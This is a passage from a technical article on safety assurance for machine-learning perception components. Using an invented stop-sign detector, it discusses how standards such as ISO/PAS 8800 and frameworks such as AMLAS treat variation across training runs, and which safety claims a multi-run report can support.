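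The detector must reach 0.90 across the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. These levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may not be viable. If the roughly 10,400 internal test images were spread evenly, each combination would have about six. One extra miss would change a combination's detection rate by 17 percentage points, so the developer could not reliably compare candidates in a single combination.

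Hawkins does not say whether the candidate models differ in their seeds, settings or architectures, how many met the requirements, or how much their scores varied. The developer already has to test every candidate to choose one, so reporting these results would require no extra training.

Hawkins asks for a development log, which would be a natural place to record repeated training runs. The log covers choices such as image mix-up, which blends pairs of training images, and the performance improvements that followed. Hawkins does not say how many runs were behind each improvement, so seed variation could account for some of the improvements.

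In the final verification, the selected model, 3b, reaches the required 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, with haze standing in for fog. This limit was measured on one set of weights. According to Hawkins, PAS 8800 requires the developer to tell the vehicle's designers if the model meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. If a retrained detector failed at a haze level of 0.4, the designers would need to know, even if its average score had not changed.

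### The three documents compared

The table sets the two ISO documents beside EASA's 2024 concept paper. EASA's objectives are guidance, and everything in the last row is advice.

| Document | About the training pipeline | About the trained model | Number of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Evidence of reproducible training and an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | Performance, stability and robustness, checked again after conversion for the aircraft's hardware | Left to the applicant |
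| ISO/PAS 8800 | A justified choice of AI methods and an argument that development measures work | Verification against the safety requirements, both alone and as part of the complete AI system | None in the requirements Hawkins lists |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Mitigation of systematic and random training errors | Test coverage, stable results under changed inputs and a confidence interval for error | None in clauses 9 and 10.2 |

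### The specification that will follow TR 5469

ISO and IEC are building on TR 5469 with a technical specification, TS 22440. They registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will contain the requirements, as a project in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application, and the committee's voting and comment period on its draft closed on 11 April 2026.

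*Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as covering properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI adds that the work includes details specific to machine learning. Both summaries are too general to show whether developers will have to measure training randomness.

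If Part 1 turns the warning about random training errors into a requirement, developers will need a testable definition of these errors. One option would be to count an error whenever a training run of an unchanged pipeline produces a model that fails a stated safety requirement. Developers could then estimate the rate of such errors, as they already do for random hardware failures.

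## Which safety claims a multi-run report can support

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each developer has to build its own safety argument, so the developer of the stop-sign detector has to decide which claims a report on 30 training runs can support.

Safety engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where they call a claim a goal. A strategy explains how the developer divides a goal into smaller ones, and a solution points to the evidence for a goal that needs no further division. Other boxes give the context in which a goal holds and the assumptions behind it.

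### Where the report fits in AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building the safety case of a learned component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the developer to fill in. If a stage fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier one, for instance to collect more data or rewrite a requirement.

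*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a peer-reviewed version of the method, using the same stop-sign example as BSI's document. It also explains that the many candidate models in that example differ because learning is partly random.

AMLAS requires the developer to document every candidate's internal test results, but the model-learning stage does not ask how widely the scores vary.

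The argument pattern for that stage has one goal about the selected model's test results and another about the development approach. The multi-run report supports the second goal, which requires the developer to justify the type of model, its settings and the training process. The verification stage concerns only the selected model, tested on data the developers have not seen.

### Burton's four categories of evidence

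*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) divides safety-case evidence into four categories. Other training runs can add evidence to each.

| Category | Example for the stop-sign detector | What other training runs add |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Share of representative signs that the detector misses | An average and a spread for the pipeline |
| Insufficiencies in the model | Separate results for snow-covered signs | Evidence of a missing requirement, if the runs disagree |
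| Operation-time measures | A map that warns of a sign the camera missed | A check that the map also catches the errors of a retrained detector |
| Design-time measures | More snowy photographs in the training data | A fair test of whether the photographs helped |

Burton argues that no category of evidence is usually enough on its own. In an example about pedestrian detection, he lists underspecification as a cause of errors, a balanced training set as the remedy, and coverage of the ODD as the measure of success. Coverage shows which conditions the data include. Comparing several training runs can also reveal that the data do not fully determine the detector's behaviour in those conditions, so it still varies by chance between runs.

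### The developer's argument

The developer of the stop-sign detector could write the following argument.

| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main goal | The detector meets its safety requirements throughout the ODD |
| Context | The definition of the ODD, including levels of rain, fog, snow and glare |
| Strategy | Argue separately about the frozen detector and the pipeline that produced it |
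| Goal for the detector | It finds at least 95% of stop signs, both overall and in snow |
| Solution | Its results on 2,000 verification signs |
| Goal for the pipeline | At least 90% of training runs produce a detector that finds at least 95% of signs |
| Solution | The multi-run report |
| Assumption | The test signs represent the signs that cars will pass |

Suppose the developer chooses the detector to deploy, and a separate team then scores all 30 on the 2,000 signs. As before, the deployed detector finds 1,930 signs, including 58 of the 60 in snow. Three of the other detectors score below 95%. The worst finds 1,884 signs (94.2%), including only 36 of the 60 in snow.

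### "The pipeline reliably yields detectors above 95%"

A multi-run report is the right evidence for this claim once the developer replaces "reliably" with a number. Three of the 30 runs failed, so the pipeline's failure rate could be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence. The developer can claim that at least 76% of runs pass, which is less than the 90% in the argument. To support 90% with 30 runs, all 30 would have had to pass.

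The claim also depends on a representative test set. An undisclosed failed run would defeat it, as would a change to anything the developer held fixed, such as the truck network that supplied the starting weights.

### "A retrained detector will also be above 95%"

The report supports this claim only if retraining changes nothing except the seed. If all failure rates are considered equally likely beforehand, 27 passes in 30 runs give the next run a (27 + 1)/(30 + 2), or 87.5%, chance of passing. That figure no longer applies if the manufacturer retrains on next winter's photographs, in which case the developer also needs runs on several years of past data.

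The manufacturer may need only a weaker claim, that every retrained detector must pass a new test before it is used on the road. Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release. The multi-run report then helps the manufacturer estimate how often a retrained detector will fail that test and how confident to be in one that passes.

### "The deployed detector meets 95% overall"

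The detector's own score supports this claim, giving a lower limit of 95.7%. The other 29 runs are hardly needed, but the report should show whether the developer used the 2,000 signs to choose the detector.

In this example, the claim would probably hold even if the developer had picked the best of 30 detectors. If each detector truly found only 95% of signs, the chance that at least one scored this well would still be below 3%. This calculation is invalid if the developer adjusted the detectors after seeing which signs they missed.

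Differences between the test and the car could also defeat the claim. In Hawkins's example, the photographs come from a different camera than the car's, so the developer has to argue that the two cameras are comparable. Paterson and colleagues describe storing the trained network's weights less precisely so that it can run on the car's smaller computer. This can make the network less accurate, so the developer has to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

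### "It meets 95% on snow-covered signs"

Neither the detector's own test nor the multi-run report establishes this claim. Finding 58 of 60 signs gives a lower limit of only 89.9%. Combining that score with a prior from the other runs could raise or lower the developer's confidence. But the detector from one of those runs found only 36 of the 60 signs, so the pipeline does not guarantee good performance in snow. A direct test would need about 500 snow-covered signs to establish the claim at the same detection rate.

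If photographs of snow are scarce, the developer may add artificial snow to existing images, as Paterson and colleagues suggest for conditions that are hard to photograph. The argument must then include evidence that artificial snow affects the detector in the same way as real snow.

The developer could help check that by scoring all 30 detectors on both the real and the artificial images, to see whether the one that found 36 of 60 real signs also does badly in artificial snow. If it does well there, the artificial images do not reproduce the problem, and a good score on them would not support the claim.

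### "The requirements fix its behaviour in the ODD"

A multi-run report can disprove this claim but not prove it. The gap between 58 and 36 signs in snow is far too large to be test noise, so the requirements and training data left the detector's behaviour in snow to chance. If all 30 runs had agreed, they might still have shared an error or disagreed in an untested condition.

Burton gives a more exact way to write such requirements. Let *A*(*i*) mean that input *i* satisfies the assumptions about where and how the system operates, and let *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) mean that the model's output on that input satisfies the safety guarantees. The ideal requirement is

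for every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Nobody can check for every input that the guarantees hold when the assumptions do, so Burton instead uses a minimum probability that they hold. Two detectors can both reach that minimum even if one misses scattered frames and the other misses the same sign in every frame. The developer could rule out the second detector by also limiting consecutive misses, which Burton gives as an example of a possible requirement.

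Several different candidates meet the requirements in the AMLAS example, so those requirements do not fully determine the detector's behaviour. A more defensible claim is that any remaining differences between acceptable detectors do not affect safety.

To support that claim, the developer must also show that the requirements themselves are right. Paterson and colleagues suggest expert review or simulating a system that meets them. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) write in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional methods may not be enough here because they may not suit machine learning well.

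A requirement can be missing from the design-stage analysis. For example, Paterson and colleagues report that deploying a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis revealed a hazard this analysis had missed, in which the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue. Developers would not have found this hazard by comparing many training runs on classification alone.

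### "Its failure rate is below one in a million"

No feasible number of training runs can support this claim. The requirement allows the detector to miss one frame in 20, so the claim only makes sense for a whole encounter with a sign, during which the car captures many frames.

Even if the deployed detector and every other run found all 2,000 test signs, the upper limit on the deployed detector's miss rate would be about 0.15%, or 1,500 in a million. Training more detectors and testing them on the same signs would not lower that limit. To lower it to one in a million, the developer would need about three million independent encounters without a failure, by the rule of three.

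Errors in the test itself also matter much more at this level. In the example from Kläs and colleagues, the 0.1% of wrong labels alone could hide a failure rate a thousand times the target.

Operation-time measures could in principle close the gap. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, and they credit it with catching at least 30% of failures in general, at 99.99% confidence. If the stop-sign detector fails in one encounter in a thousand, a monitor would have to catch 99.9% of those failures to reduce the rate to one in a million.

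Showing with 95% confidence that at most one failure in a thousand goes uncaught would take about 3,000 failures, all of them caught. A detector that fails once in a thousand encounters would take about three million encounters to produce that many, so the developer saves no testing unless they can produce realistic failures artificially.

A target this low makes more sense for the whole vehicle. Dong and colleagues divide a system's target into requirements for its components using fault trees, which show how component failures combine to cause a system failure. If the car also uses a map, the developer needs to know how often the map and the detector fail together. The developer cannot learn this by training more detectors without data on the map.

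### What the report should contain

An assessor can judge the report only if it gives enough detail to check the calculations. The entries below continue the invented example.

| Item | Entry for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Sources varied | Weights of the final layer, data order and data augmentation |
| Sources held fixed | Truck network, training photographs, settings, processors and software versions |
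| Number of runs | 30, with the seeds listed before training |
| Stopping rule | Stop when validation loss has not improved for ten epochs |
| Confidence threshold | Set separately for each detector on development data, to keep false alarms below 1% of frames |
| Results of every run | Signs found by each of the 30 detectors, including the three that failed |
| Results per ODD condition | Number of signs tested and found by each detector in snow, rain, fog, glare and so on |
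| Worst run | 1,884 of 2,000 signs overall and 36 of 60 in snow |
| Type of interval | Exact one-sided limit on the share of failed runs, at 95% confidence |
| Choice of the deployed detector | Fewest missed signs on internal test data, before anyone tested it on the 2,000 signs |
| Acceptance rule | All 30 detectors must find at least 95% of the 2,000 signs |

A detector can miss fewer signs if its threshold is set to allow more false alarms. If developers set a different threshold for each run, they can make unequal detectors look equally good on missed signs.

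The developer should also explain any trade-off behind the choice of detector. Hawkins and colleagues describe five models that all exceed the minimum accuracy for every type of object, but each is best at a different type. The right choice may differ between towns and the countryside, so an assessor needs to know which conditions the developer had in mind.

The developer has to set the acceptance rule before seeing the results. In the example, the worst detector scored 94.2%, so a developer who lowered the limit to 94% afterwards could report 30 passes out of 30.

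Reporting detailed results can also make verification data unsuitable for reuse. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who can see the data may work around particular examples instead of improving the model generally. If the developers learn which of the 2,000 signs each detector missed, the manufacturer will need new signs to verify the next version.

### How a report can mislead

Suppose a developer trains 33 detectors, dismisses three low-scoring runs as faulty and reports 30 passes out of 30. The reported results limit the failure rate to 9.5%, but the full results allow a rate of up to about 22%. The assessor can compare the report with the list of seeds and the computing cluster's record of training jobs. The assessor could also choose ten new seeds and have the developer train with them. If one run in 11 fails, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the ten new runs will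 fail.

A shared test set can make the average look too precise. To check the stated uncertainty, an assessor needs a table with one row per sign and one column per detector. A bootstrap over the rows shows how much the average depends on the choice of signs. The assessor should also compare recording times and places, because photographs from one drive may be in both the training and test sets.

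An average can hide poor performance in one condition, as the worst detector's 94.2% average hides its result in snow. An assessor can find such cases by recalculating the scores from the counts for each run and condition.

Looking at many separate counts creates the opposite risk of mistaking chance for a real weakness. Suppose 30 detectors each have a 97% chance of finding any given sign in each of 20 conditions, with 60 test signs per condition. About five or six of the 600 results would be 90% or lower by chance alone. The assessor should therefore ask for a retest on new signs before treating one low score as a real weakness.

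### Published safety cases

Paterson and colleagues describe several published uses of AMLAS, including on a pedestrian emergency braking system and a wildfire alert system. Their summaries cover safety requirements, simulation and hazard control, but not how results varied between training runs.

Another case concerns the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for patients with sepsis. Reinforcement learning results can differ greatly between runs, so an assessor would have good reason to ask whether retraining the AI Clinician with a new seed would change the recommended doses.
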